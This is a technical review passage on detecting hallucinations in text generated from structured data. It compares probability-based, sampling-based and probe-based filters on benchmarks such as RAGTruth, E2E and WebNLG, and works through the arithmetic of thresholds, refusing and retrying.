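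Even the highest value can mislead. A correct word may be improbable because there are many good ways to express the fact, and the model may assign a high probability to a wrong word because it has learned to write it. In the example, "aged" has a probability of 0.9, although the sentence must then state an age that the data doesn't include. A generator fine-tuned on biographies that usually give an age will assign a high probability to the word here.

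Higher confidence can even be a sign of error. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models on exam and mathematics questions with their reasoning mode on and off. Answers to which the 8-billion-parameter model assigned a higher probability were more likely to be right with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with it on.

Many online services don't reveal the generator's word probabilities. A second model can estimate them, but Manakul and colleagues found that these estimates worked noticeably worse than the generator's actual probabilities.

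### RAGTruth and its error rates

Most tests of these filters on text written from structured data use the Yelp business overviews in RAGTruth. To build it, Niu and colleagues gave six models from 2023 the same 2,965 inputs. Of these, 1,033 were business records with fields such as parking, Wi-Fi and outdoor seating, and the rest asked for news summaries or answers based on short passages.

Two annotators marked the errors in each response, and a third reviewed large disagreements. The first two agreed on whether a response contained an error 92 percent of the time, and on the exact words 79 percent of the time.

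Sixty-nine percent of the business overviews contained errors, as did about 30 percent of the summaries and answers. Many of the errors in the overviews involved mishandled times and attributes. GPT-3.5 made errors in 26 percent of its overviews and GPT-4 in 28 percent, while the four open models made them in 84 to 95 percent.

Such high rates make some filters look better than they are. In the test set, 64 percent of the overviews contain an error, so a filter that flags every overview has a flag precision of 64 percent, a catch rate of 100 percent, and an F1 of 78 percent. A prompted GPT-4-turbo got exactly these scores, so it flagged all 900 overviews.

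AUROC is the probability that a filter rates a random wrong text as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing at random gives 0.5. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) tested filters on RAGTruth responses from four models. Perplexity, which summarises how improbable a text's words are, had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.71. A measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible words did better, at 0.70 to 0.77.

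Yeh and colleagues' own filter, LUMINA, replaces the source with unrelated documents and measures how much the word probabilities change. If "outdoor seating" is just as probable when the model has a different source, the words probably came from memory. LUMINA combines this with a measure of how late in its layers the model settles on a word. It needs no labelled errors for training, and its AUROC was 0.74 to 0.86.

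### Comparing several samples

A filter can also have the generator write the same text several times and look for disagreement. If the model has invented Arthur Morry's age, it may write 79 in one sample and 64 in the next. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al.) scores each sentence against the extra samples. In one version, a language model decides whether each sample supports the sentence, and the share of "no" answers is the score. If 16 of 20 samples don't support "aged 79", the score is 0.8. This version also penalises a correct fact that the other samples leave out.

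Differences in wording complicate the comparison, because ten samples can state one fact in ten ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure uncertainty over meanings instead of words. An entailment model puts two answers in the same group if each follows from the other. If pᵢ is the share of samples in group i, the semantic entropy is:

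H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If ten samples give Morry's age as 79 four times, 81 three times, 64 twice and 70 once, the entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 1.28. If all ten give Brisbane as his place of death, each in different words, they form one group and the entropy is 0. Counting each wording separately would have given 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

Generating the extra samples takes a lot of computation. SelfCheckGPT's original test used 20 samples for each text, and Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) report in *Grounding Probes* that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as generating the text once.

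SelfCheckGPT's extra sampling helped little on RAGTruth. Niu and colleagues ran it with three extra samples per response. For business overviews, it caught 83 percent of those with hallucinations, and 68 percent of the overviews it flagged contained one. These figures imply that it also flagged about 70 percent of the correct overviews. Three samples may be too few for a fair test, but Yeh and colleagues also found that SelfCheckGPT performed close to chance on RAGTruth as a whole, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.57.

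### Errors that a model repeats

Sampling can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If all ten samples contain the false claim that Morry was 79, the semantic entropy is 0, as it is for a fact copied from the data. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to "confabulations", errors that are arbitrary and so vary between samples.

Many added facts follow patterns the model has learned. If a generator's training texts usually name a team's next opponent, it will keep naming one, and a model that associates "largest city" with "county seat" may write "county seat" in every sample.

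Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the problem on trivia and science questions. They counted an error as repeated if 15 samples all meant the same as the model's most probable answer. Across four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36–0.54 for repeated errors. Semantic entropy was bound to do poorly on repeated errors, since their definition requires all the samples to agree. But the AUROC for word probabilities, which involve no sampling, also fell, from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63.

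Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. On one mathematics test, two wrong answers to the same question from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 matched 38 percent of the time with reasoning off and 51 percent with it on. Althoubi found an increase in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five tests. Reasoning also made errors less common, with the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct falling from 37 to 14 percent on average. A sampling filter would therefore have fewer errors to find, but the rest would be harder to detect. No one has repeated this experiment on data-to-text generation.

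### Probes

For each word it processes, every layer of a language model produces a hidden state, typically several thousand numbers. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind is linear:

P(error) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the hidden state, w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training sets w and b so that P is high for words or texts that people labelled as wrong and low for the rest. It doesn't change the language model.

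CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes on three tasks, including data-to-text. Llama-2-13B wrote 4,998 restaurant descriptions from E2E attributes. Given only a name and a high price range, it wrote that one restaurant was by the riverside and near Raja Indian Cuisine. Three annotators checked each description, and 54 percent contained an error. The researchers chose settings that would produce a mixture of good and bad texts, so 54 percent isn't the model's normal error rate.

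The best probe combined hidden states from all the words and layers. The table gives F1 scores for recognising descriptions with errors.

| Filter | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random flags, at the most favourable rate | 0.71 |
| Word probabilities | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 0.74 |
| A further expert annotator | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on real errors in E2E descriptions | 0.90 |
| Probe trained on artificial errors in E2E descriptions | 0.71 |

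The probe's judgments matched the three annotators' majority verdict more often than the expert's did, though the probe was trained on thousands of the annotators' labels. The probe and the expert both scored 0.56 at locating the wrong words within a description.

A probe trained on artificial errors, which researchers made by changing the attributes and keeping the text, did no better than random flags on real errors. The same probe scored 0.99 on new artificial errors, so a high score on artificial errors is weak evidence that a probe can detect real ones.

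Probes also did not transfer between tasks. Three probes were trained on equal amounts of data and tested on E2E descriptions. The one trained on E2E descriptions scored 0.86, the one trained on conversations scored 0.71, and the one trained on news summaries scored 0.06, catching almost none of the errors. Each probe may have learned features of its own task instead of a general sign of hallucination. CH-Wang and colleagues accept that such a sign may not exist.

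They also fed Llama-2-13B's texts to the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the model and trained probes on the hidden states of those versions. The results were not significantly different from those with Llama-2-13B's own hidden states, so a probe doesn't need the hidden states of the model that wrote the text.

A second model also helps detect repeated errors, because different models tend to repeat different ones. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6 percent of cases. Tan and colleagues combined a probe on the generator with a probe on another model. This raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's repeated errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

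### Grounding Probes

Rathmayr and colleagues use a separate model, the observer, instead of the generator's hidden states. The observer processes the source data, the instruction and the finished response, but generates no text. The filter therefore works with any generator, including one available only as an online service.

It has three steps:

1. Take the observer's hidden state for each word of the response, from a layer near the middle of the model.
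2. Average these hidden states into a single list of numbers, h.
3. Compute the probability that the response contains an unsupported statement, P = σ(w · h + b).

Averaging matters. A probe on a single word's hidden state had an AUROC at least 0.10 lower.

Rathmayr and colleagues trained the probe on 15,090 RAGTruth responses. The largest observer's hidden states have 5,120 numbers, which is enough for a probe to memorise the training set. An unrestricted probe had an AUROC of almost 1 on the training responses but only 0.80 on new ones. They therefore compressed the hidden state to 512 combinations of its numbers before training. Penalising large weights more heavily works equally well. With either method, the trained probe reduces to the formula above.

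The table shows results on 2,700 test responses, 35 percent of which contain errors. The times are for one response on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Filter | AUROC | F1 | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, asked directly | 0.661 | 0.239 | – |
| LettuceDetect (large) | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 |
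| LettuceDetect and the 3B probe | 0.915 | 0.809 | at least 81 |
| LettuceDetect and the 14B probe | 0.924 | 0.820 | at least 198 |

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) describes the other filter in the table, a fine-tuned text classifier with 396 million parameters. For each word of a response, it estimates the probability that the source doesn't support it. It joins neighbouring words with probabilities above 0.5 into spans, so a person can see which words to check, unlike with a probe on an averaged hidden state. On RAGTruth's business overviews, it caught 87 percent of the wrong texts and flagged about one in six of the correct ones.

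The combined filter takes a weighted average of the probe's score and LettuceDetect's highest word score. The times in the last two rows assume that both run at once without slowing each other down. In practice, running them together took a third longer, which is still far less than the seconds that sampling takes.

The probe loses its advantage on data-to-text generation. On business overviews, its AUROC was between 0.861 and 0.880, depending on the observer, while LettuceDetect's was 0.897. The probe was clearly better only on news summaries, where it scored 0.838 and LettuceDetect scored 0.746. Overviews closely follow the fields of a record, which probably makes unsupported words easier to spot from the text alone.

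The overall figures also overstate how well the filters detect errors. Overviews are wrong more often than summaries, so a filter gains AUROC just by scoring every overview as more suspect than every summary. Averaging the three tasks' separate AUROCs removes this effect and lowers the combined filter's result from 0.924 to 0.901.

Asking the observers directly whether a response contained anything unsupported gave an AUROC between 0.418 and 0.728. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information missing from the models' answers. But the probe was trained on 15,090 labelled responses, while the direct question used a single untuned prompt with no examples. Training makes a large difference to direct answers too. After Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth to write out the wrong spans, its F1 on business overviews was 88 percent, about the same as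 LettuceDetect's.

Performance also depends on which model wrote the text.

| Generator | Responses with errors | LettuceDetect (AUROC) | 14B probe (AUROC) | Combined (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9% | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10% | 0.731 | 0.824 | 0.858 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38% | 0.873 | 0.865 | 0.904 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46% | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50% | 0.820 | 0.842 | 0.875 |
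| Mistral-7B | 56% | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.931 |

On GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the probe's F1 fell to about 0.40, and the combined filter's to between 0.56 and 0.58. This is partly because false alarms make up more of the flags when errors are rare. The probe also used the same cut-off for every generator, and a cut-off suited to a 35 percent error rate flags too many responses at 10 percent. But the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the error rate or the cut-off, was also lower, which suggests that these two models' errors are harder to recognise. GPT-4 gave only 42 wrong responses, so that difference is uncertain.

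Leaving one generator's texts out of the training data changed the probe's AUROC on those texts by no more than about 0.02. That is good evidence that the probe works across these six generators, but all of them date from 2023. On HaluEval, another collection, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. HaluEval has no data-to-text task, so the evidence for data-to-text comes entirely from Yelp records.

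### When detection is possible in principle

The successful filters in this section learned from labelled errors. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that, in an idealised setting, labelled errors can make detection possible where it would otherwise be impossible.

In their framework, K is the set of all true statements, and G is the set of statements that a language model can generate. The language model hallucinates if G contains any statement outside K. A detector isn't given K, but it has a list of candidate sets that includes K, and it can check whether a particular statement is in G or in a particular candidate set. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. After each one, it guesses whether the language model hallucinates. It succeeds if its guesses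 are all correct from some point on.

The first theorem is that a detector can succeed for every possible K and G if and only if some method can eventually identify K from the true statements alone. For many collections of candidates for K, no such method exists.

A classic kind of example uses numbers as statements. Suppose K is either all the positive whole numbers or only those up to some limit, and the language model can generate every positive whole number. An opponent who controls the order of the examples first shows the detector the number 1 repeatedly. If the limit were 1, the model would be hallucinating, so a successful detector must eventually report hallucination. The opponent then adds 2 and repeats 1 and 2 until the detector reports hallucination again, then adds 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so K is the full set and the model never hallucinated, but the detector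 has wrongly reported hallucination infinitely many times.

Some infinite collections are less difficult. In an example from Karbasi and colleagues, each candidate contains all the multiples of one number. If K is the multiples of 6, the number 6 will eventually appear, and the smallest number seen so far then identifies K. Karbasi and colleagues state that no detector exists for this collection, but that appears to be a mistake.

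In the second theorem, the detector now receives every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. It reports hallucination if the language model can generate any statement labelled false so far. If the model can generate a false statement, the detector will receive that statement after a finite time and be right from then on. If the model can't, the detector never reports hallucination. This works for any list of candidates.

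The theorem guarantees success only eventually, and only if every possible statement is labeled correctly. It doesn't give a catch rate for a filter trained on 15,090 responses. It also concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, not whether a particular text is wrong. The impossibility result applies least to filters that have the source data, because the data largely determines which statements a text may contain. It is more relevant to filters that must judge whether a statement is true of the world.

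Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong. They also suggest studying detectors that report only whether the share of false statements exceeds a threshold. Such a detector would be closer to what an operator needs, since almost any generator will eventually produce a false statement.

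## Added facts, the errors that filters most often miss

Filters that compare a text with its data catch most omissions and changed facts but often miss added facts. A filter can check for omissions one triple at a time because the data lists everything the text should contain, but there is no list of what a generator might add. People also disagree about which additions are errors, so the size of the problem is hard to measure.

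### Finding a claim before checking it

Priyanka and colleagues gave their LLM judges a worked example of an added fact. The data consists of two triples about a novel:

- (A Loyal Character Dancer, country, United States)
- (United States, ethnic group, Asian Americans)

According to the text, the novel "is published in English in the United States", where Asian Americans are one of the ethnic groups.

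Checking for omissions takes two questions, one per triple. The same questions can reveal a changed fact, because a triple fails the check if the text gives the wrong value for it. To find an addition, a filter must first split the text into claims, and "in English" is easy to miss when the data supports the rest of the clause. The filter must then compare each claim with all the triples together, since a claim can follow from two triples combined but not from either one alone.

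The word "published" in the example may also be an addition, because "country" in the data could mean the country where the story is set. The explanation given with the example lists only "in English" as an error.

### A human check of two LLM judges

Priyanka and colleagues compared the judges' answers with human labels on 220 texts, which T5-large and Nemotron-3-Ultra generated from the same 110 WebNLG graphs. One researcher answered the judges' three questions about faithfulness for each text and recorded missing triples. A second researcher then reviewed every error the first had marked, and every judge's flag where the first had found no error.

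| Kind of error | Found by people | Caught by DeepSeek | Caught by GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that omit a triple | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Changed facts | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Added facts | 12 | 1 | 0 |

The catch rate was one in twelve, or 8 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as about 38 percent, still far below the rates for the other errors.

All nine of Nemotron's unfaithful texts contained added facts, so the judges would be almost useless as filters for it. DeepSeek flagged six of its texts, only one of them correctly, and withholding all six would reduce the share of unfaithful texts from 8.2 to 7.7 percent. GLM flagged two texts, both faithful, and withholding them would raise the share to 8.3 percent. The judges are far more useful for T5-large, whose errors are mostly changed facts.

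Only one person labelled all the study's texts, and the reviewer could see the judges' explanations, so the catch rates are probably too high. A more lenient annotator might have accepted some of the twelve additions. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. Ten changed and three added facts can account for at most 13 of T5-large's texts, but the published total of unfaithful texts is 14.

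The judges' setup may explain part of the result. The judges answered a separate question about each triple but only one question about all possible additions. Both were also fast models with reasoning turned off. A judge that reasons, or that checks one claim at a time, might do better, but Priyanka and colleagues didn't test either. However, their result is consistent with the 2024 GEM task, where LLM judges gave most texts close to full marks for not adding facts.

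### Artificial additions

On artificial WebNLG errors, added facts account for much of the gap between a prompted GPT-5.1 and XQDT, the fine-tuned verifier that lists each mismatch. The table gives F1 scores for GPT-5.1 and two versions of XQDT.

| | Omitted, exact match | Changed, exact match | Added, exact match | Added, by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 82% | 78% | 18% | 73% |
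| XQDT (Qwen3-8B) | 97% | 97% | 79% | 93% |
| XQDT (Llama 3.1-8B) | 94% | 96% | 82% | 94% |

An exact match requires the same subject, relation and object as the answer key. A model can copy the triple from the data for an omission or a changed fact, but for an addition it has to compose a triple from the text and guess the key's name for the relation. If the key is (Almond, order, Rosales), a model that writes (Almond, belongs to order, Rosales) gets no credit.

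The similarity score gives partial credit for triples with similar meanings. On it, GPT-5.1 has a recall of 85 percent and a precision of 64 percent, so it finds most artificial additions but also reports many that aren't there. The score is generous, because two triples about the same subject can look alike but state different facts. Still, much of GPT-5.1's low exact-match score comes from differences in naming. XQDT also has trouble with unfamiliar names. A version that Efimov-Zhang and colleagues trained only on WebNLG scored 18 percent by exact match and 80 percent by similarity on artificial E2E additions.

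### Additions in real texts

Versions of XQDT trained on data that included E2E scored 94 to 98 percent on artificial E2E additions. On real E2E outputs labelled by crowdworkers, the same versions had an F1 of only 18.7 to 24.1 percent for finding texts with additions. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues did not test GPT-5.1 on these texts.

| Filter | Missing content: catch rate | Missing content: flag precision | Added content: catch rate | Added content: flag precision |
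|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment in both directions | 90% | 68% | 33% | 31% |
| XQDT (Qwen3-8B) | 83% | 70% | 23% | 24% |
| Data-QuestEval | 14% | 37% | 6% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, prompted | 99.8% | 25% | 93% | 4% |

Gemma's high catch rate is not very useful, because it flags almost everything. Its figures also imply that at most about 4 percent of the texts are labeled "added", so even a low false alarm rate produces more wrong flags than right ones.

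One explanation for the drop is that artificial additions differ from real ones. Many are made by deleting a triple from the data, so the addition is a complete fact that the triple used to state. In E2E, the fact always concerns one of seven attributes. Additions made by a generator can be vaguer or involve only one word. The hidden-state probe trained on artificial errors also failed on real ones.

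The other explanation is that the labels are unreliable. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues measured the crowdworkers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.369 for missing content but only 0.104 for added content. If each worker marks a share p of the texts, a second worker confirms the first one's mark with probability α + (1 − α)p. This is 14 percent for additions, with p at 4 percent, and 53 percent for missing content, with p at 25 percent. If the second worker were scored as a filter against the first, their F1 on additions would therefore be about 14 percent, which is worse than XQDT's.

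The labels may have caused some of the disagreement, because workers could choose only "ok", "missing" or "added" and had no option for a wrong value. If a text placed a riverside pub in the city centre, one worker might reasonably choose "missing" and another "added". Language models can't simply replace the workers, either. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, found that models agreed only moderately with skilled human annotators on tasks that included marking errors in data-to-text outputs, although the models made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers.

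Better labels seem to help. Three researchers labelled the errors in KELM, the collection of automatically generated texts, and their alpha across all kinds of error was 0.57 for judging reported errors and 0.65 for adding missed ones. On this data, the 8-billion-parameter XQDT scored 70 percent on additions, compared with 60 percent on omissions and 59 percent on changed facts. The evidence is weak because the sample had only 60 pairs of data and text, the researchers started from XQDT's own reports, and two other sizes of XQDT scored 51 and 47 percent on additions.

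Unreliable labels probably explain much of the poor E2E result, but they don't easily explain why the judges missed eleven of twelve additions in the study by Priyanka and colleagues, where a second researcher had reviewed the labels. GPT-5.1 found 85 percent of the artificial additions, which suggests that those are easier to find than real ones, though it is a different model and had a different prompt.

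### Filters that start from the text

At least one filter catches additions more often than contradictions. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, hide each word of the output in turn and use a small model to search the source for a matching word. If nothing in the source matches well, the filter flags the hidden word. On question answering and news summaries, the filter caught 76 percent of obvious additions and 83 percent of subtle ones, but only 16 to 18 percent of contradictions.

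The filter works well on additions because an invented detail, unlike most contradictions, often has no counterpart in the source. In one contradiction, the output claimed that a pharmacists' association had "urged" certain laws when the source listed laws it opposed. The filter correctly matched "urged" to the corresponding word in the source, but passed the error because the surrounding text was so similar. It also flags too much, since less than half of the text it marked was wrong.

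Yamada and Arase left out data-to-text generation because its input isn't ordinary prose, so the pattern may not hold there. In *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, Ogasa and Arase (2025) trained a classifier on attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier word. On RAGTruth's business overviews, the classifier caught about 65 percent of the words in obvious contradictions, 51 to 53 percent of those in obvious additions and 29 to 38 percent of those in subtle additions. On question answering, it did better on obvious additions, catching 60 to 74 percent of the words in them and only about 4 percent of those in obvious contradictions.

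Business records may make contradictions unusually easy to learn, because the same few fields recur. In a typical case from *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring language models through their attention, a restaurant's record has "false" for outdoor seating and for a romantic atmosphere, but the overview claims both. Such phrases appear often in the thousands of overviews used to train a classifier. But in the same comparison by Ogasa and Arase, a fine-tuned Llama 3 caught 52 percent of the obvious additions and 44 percent of the obvious contradictions, so the type of filter matters as well as the data.

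### Borderline wordings

On the full WebNLG test set, the judges did catch some additions of one kind, in which the text rewords a relation so that it means more than it does in the data. Priyanka and colleagues give three examples.

| Relation in the data | Wording in the text | When the wording would be false |
|---|---|---|
| club | plays for | The person coaches the team or has left it |
| language | official language | People speak the language, but it has no legal status |
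| largest city | county seat | The county government sits in a smaller town |

"Plays for" is the hardest of these to judge. The human-written text for the footballer Abel Hernandez keeps the relation's name and calls Uruguay's national team his club. GPT-5-mini wrote a garbled sentence, then added a note suggesting that "plays for" would also be correct. Most readers would agree that a footballer plays for his club, but the present tense also implies that Hernandez still plays there, and the triple has no date. "Has played for" would avoid that implication.

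A useful test is to assume the triple is true and ask how often the sentence would still be false. A sentence that adds "county seat" would often be false, because a county's largest city may not be its seat of government. "Official language" also needs evidence that the triple doesn't provide.

Filters sometimes flag such wordings when they are correct and pass them when they are wrong. On KELM, XQDT flagged an error in a text that placed Rosewood "in the Division of Farrer, New South Wales", because the data used the relation "located in the administrative territorial entity". The researchers judged this a false alarm, and false alarms made up 74 percent of the 8-billion-parameter version's mistakes. But XQDT also passed a text saying that the writer Max Frisch was nominated for the Heinrich Heine Prize, although the data listed him as having received it. A stricter filter would catch the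 second case but raise more false alarms like the first.

An operator can reduce the problem of reworded relations by listing which wordings are acceptable for each relation. For example, the list could allow "has played for" under "club" and forbid "county seat" under "largest city". It would be short for E2E but long for WebNLG, and it would not help with a free-standing addition such as "in English".

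### Strict and lenient standards

Under a strict standard, a filter flags any statement that the data doesn't support, even if it is true. The judge in *LEMON* applies this standard and flagged a correct explanation of DNA replication because the source passage didn't contain it. The main advantage of a strict filter is that it needs only the source data. A lenient filter passes true additions, so it also needs outside knowledge to identify them. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), a study of news summaries and similar texts, classifies statements that need outside knowledge separately, and reports that models without access to such knowledge struggled to detect the unfaithful ones among them.

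Leniency makes more sense when the reader wants more than the data. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that additions can be acceptable or even necessary in conversation, provided they are true. A strict filter can also make false additions harder to notice by flagging true ones as well. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts contain an addition, and 20 of those additions are false. A filter that catches half of the true additions and half of the false ones, and flags no other texts, flags 50 texts, 40 of which contain nothing untrue. A reviewer may soon stop taking the flags seriously.

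Some researchers use extra labels to avoid the choice. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) has annotators label incorrect, "not checkable" and misleading statements separately. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of labelled summaries, adds "benign" and "questionable". *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that a benign addition is supported by world knowledge but isn't in the article. However, annotators agreed poorly on both "benign" and "questionable".

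When a text should express only what is in a record, a strict standard with a written list of exceptions is more practical, because neither the filter nor the annotators have to determine whether an added fact is true. There is more reason to allow added facts in a chatbot that answers from a knowledge graph, but its filter then needs a second source to check them against.

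## Refusing, retrying or correcting a flagged statement

When a filter flags a statement, an operator can withhold it, correct it, replace it with a sentence from a template, or have the generator try again. Withholding lets through the fewest errors but leaves gaps. Retrying fills the gaps, but the new texts are wrong more often. Good templates can fill the gaps with few errors. Some filters act earlier, while the generator is still producing the text.

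### Setting the threshold

Most filters score each statement, and the operator chooses the threshold for flagging. A stricter threshold catches more errors but blocks more correct statements. The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of statements that are wrong before filtering. The table shows what happens to 1,000 statements when the filter has a catch rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent.

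| | 10% wrong before filtering | 1% wrong before filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Correct statements flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Flag precision | 80/170 = 47% | 8/107 = 7% |
| Statements released | 830 | 893 |
| Errors among those released | 20 (2.4%) | 2 (0.2%) |

The filter is the same in both columns. With fewer errors to find, it still flags a tenth of the correct statements, and these swamp the eight real errors. For a base rate e, a catch rate c and a false alarm rate f:

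- Flag precision = ec / (ec + (1 − e)f)
- Error rate after filtering = e(1 − c) / (e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f))
- Share of statements released = 1 − ec − (1 − e)f

The formulas are simpler in terms of odds, the number of wrong statements for each correct one. Filtering multiplies the odds of an error by (1 − c)/(1 − f) among released statements and by c/f among flagged ones. Here the factor for released statements is 0.2/0.9, so the filter cuts their odds of an error by a factor of 4.5 at any base rate. The factor for flagged statements is 8, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 8 to 99. For half of the flags to be right at a base rate of 1 percent, c/f would have to be 99, which with a catch rate of 80 percent means a false alarm rate of about 0.8 percent.

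Whether to act on the flags depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that releasing a wrong statement is ten times as harmful as blocking a correct one. If 10 percent of 1,000 statements are wrong, releasing them all does 1,000 units of harm. Blocking every flagged statement reduces this to 20 × 10 + 90 = 290, because the filter misses 20 wrong statements and blocks 90 correct ones. If only 1 percent are wrong, releasing everything does 10 × 10 = 100 units of harm and blocking the flagged statements does 2 × 10 + 99 = 119, so the operator would do better without the filter. If a wrong statement is h times as harmful as a blocked correct one, blocking reduces harm only when flag precision, the share of flagged statements that are wrong, is above 1/(1 + h), which is about 9 percent for h = 10.

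Withholding a whole text whenever any statement is flagged blocks more correct content. If each correct statement passes the filter 90 percent of the time and false alarms are independent, a fully correct text of five statements gets through 0.9⁵ = 59 percent of the time. Removing only the flagged statement keeps the rest of the text, provided that the filter identifies the statement and the remaining sentences still make sense.

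### Refusing or retrying

Retrying means generating new texts for the same input until one passes the filter. Let p be the probability that the generator's text is right, a the probability that the filter passes a right text, and b the probability that it passes a wrong one. Each attempt has three possible outcomes:

- A right text passes, with probability pa.
- A wrong text passes, with probability (1 − p)b.
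- The filter rejects the text, and the generator starts again.

A rejection puts the system back where it began, so the balance between the first two outcomes never changes. However many retries it takes, the accepted text is right with probability

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) also gives the result for a limited number of attempts, N. If s = pa + (1 − p)b is the chance that a single attempt passes, the system releases a right text with probability (pa/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ). The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes. It grows with N but can't exceed 1, so more attempts can't raise the probability above pa/s.

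If all inputs were equally hard, refusing and retrying would therefore give the same error rate among released texts, but the rates differ when some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a is 0.9, b is 0.2, and the generator is right 95 percent of the time on nine inputs out of ten and 45 percent of the time on the rest. Overall it is wrong 10 percent of the time, as in the first column of the earlier table.

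| Policy for 1,000 inputs | Texts released | Wrong texts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse after one rejection | 830 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Retry once | 960 | 27 | 2.8% |
| Retry twice | 986 | 29 | 3.0% |
| Retry until a text passes | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |

Under every policy, 1.2 percent of accepted texts from easy inputs are wrong, compared with 21 percent of those from hard inputs. Refusing blocks almost half of the texts from hard inputs, so they make up only 6 percent of released texts. Unlimited retrying brings their share back up to 10 percent and adds 170 texts, 12 of them wrong. The operator has to decide whether a text with a 7 percent chance of error is better than none.

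The risk that a passing text is wrong also rises with each attempt, because most of the easy inputs pass early. In this example, 2.4 percent of the texts that pass at the first attempt are wrong, compared with 5 percent at the second and 10 percent at the third. Allowing only one retry gains most of the extra coverage and avoids the later attempts, where the error rate is highest.

### Evidence from retrying in other tasks

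Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in computer programs. The filter was a set of unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare its output with the right answer. Models wrote at least 200 solutions to each problem in one benchmark, and a larger set of hidden tests showed which of the passing programs were correct. The share of accepted programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and programs that passed on the remaining hard problems were more likely to be wrong.

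Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to wrong programs. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models, even if computation was free. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all. Errors accumulated faster with some models than with others, and the researchers could not identify why.

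The ceiling also limits how much retries can help a weak generator. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, a generator that is right 45 percent of the time reaches 79 percent with unlimited retries, so one that is right 80 percent of the time beats it without a filter. Stroebl and colleagues found that several weaker models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they retried. Their experiments covered only programming, but the formula holds for any task in which the attempts are independent.

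Assuming that retries are independent is a strong assumption. A generator that always picks the most probable word writes the same text every time, so retrying requires random sampling or a changed prompt. Even then, some inputs may almost never succeed. In Iyengar's data on 128 mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B's success rate per attempt averaged 27 percent. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96 percent of them. The measured rates for individual problems imply only 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of them. Switching models is a limited remedy, since Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same problems (the two models' success rates had a correlation of 0.80).

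Retrying doesn't improve accuracy if the filter passes right and wrong texts equally often (a = b), because the formula then reduces to p, the generator's original accuracy. The LLM judges that missed eleven of twelve added facts are close to this case, so retrying until they approve a text would remove few additions.

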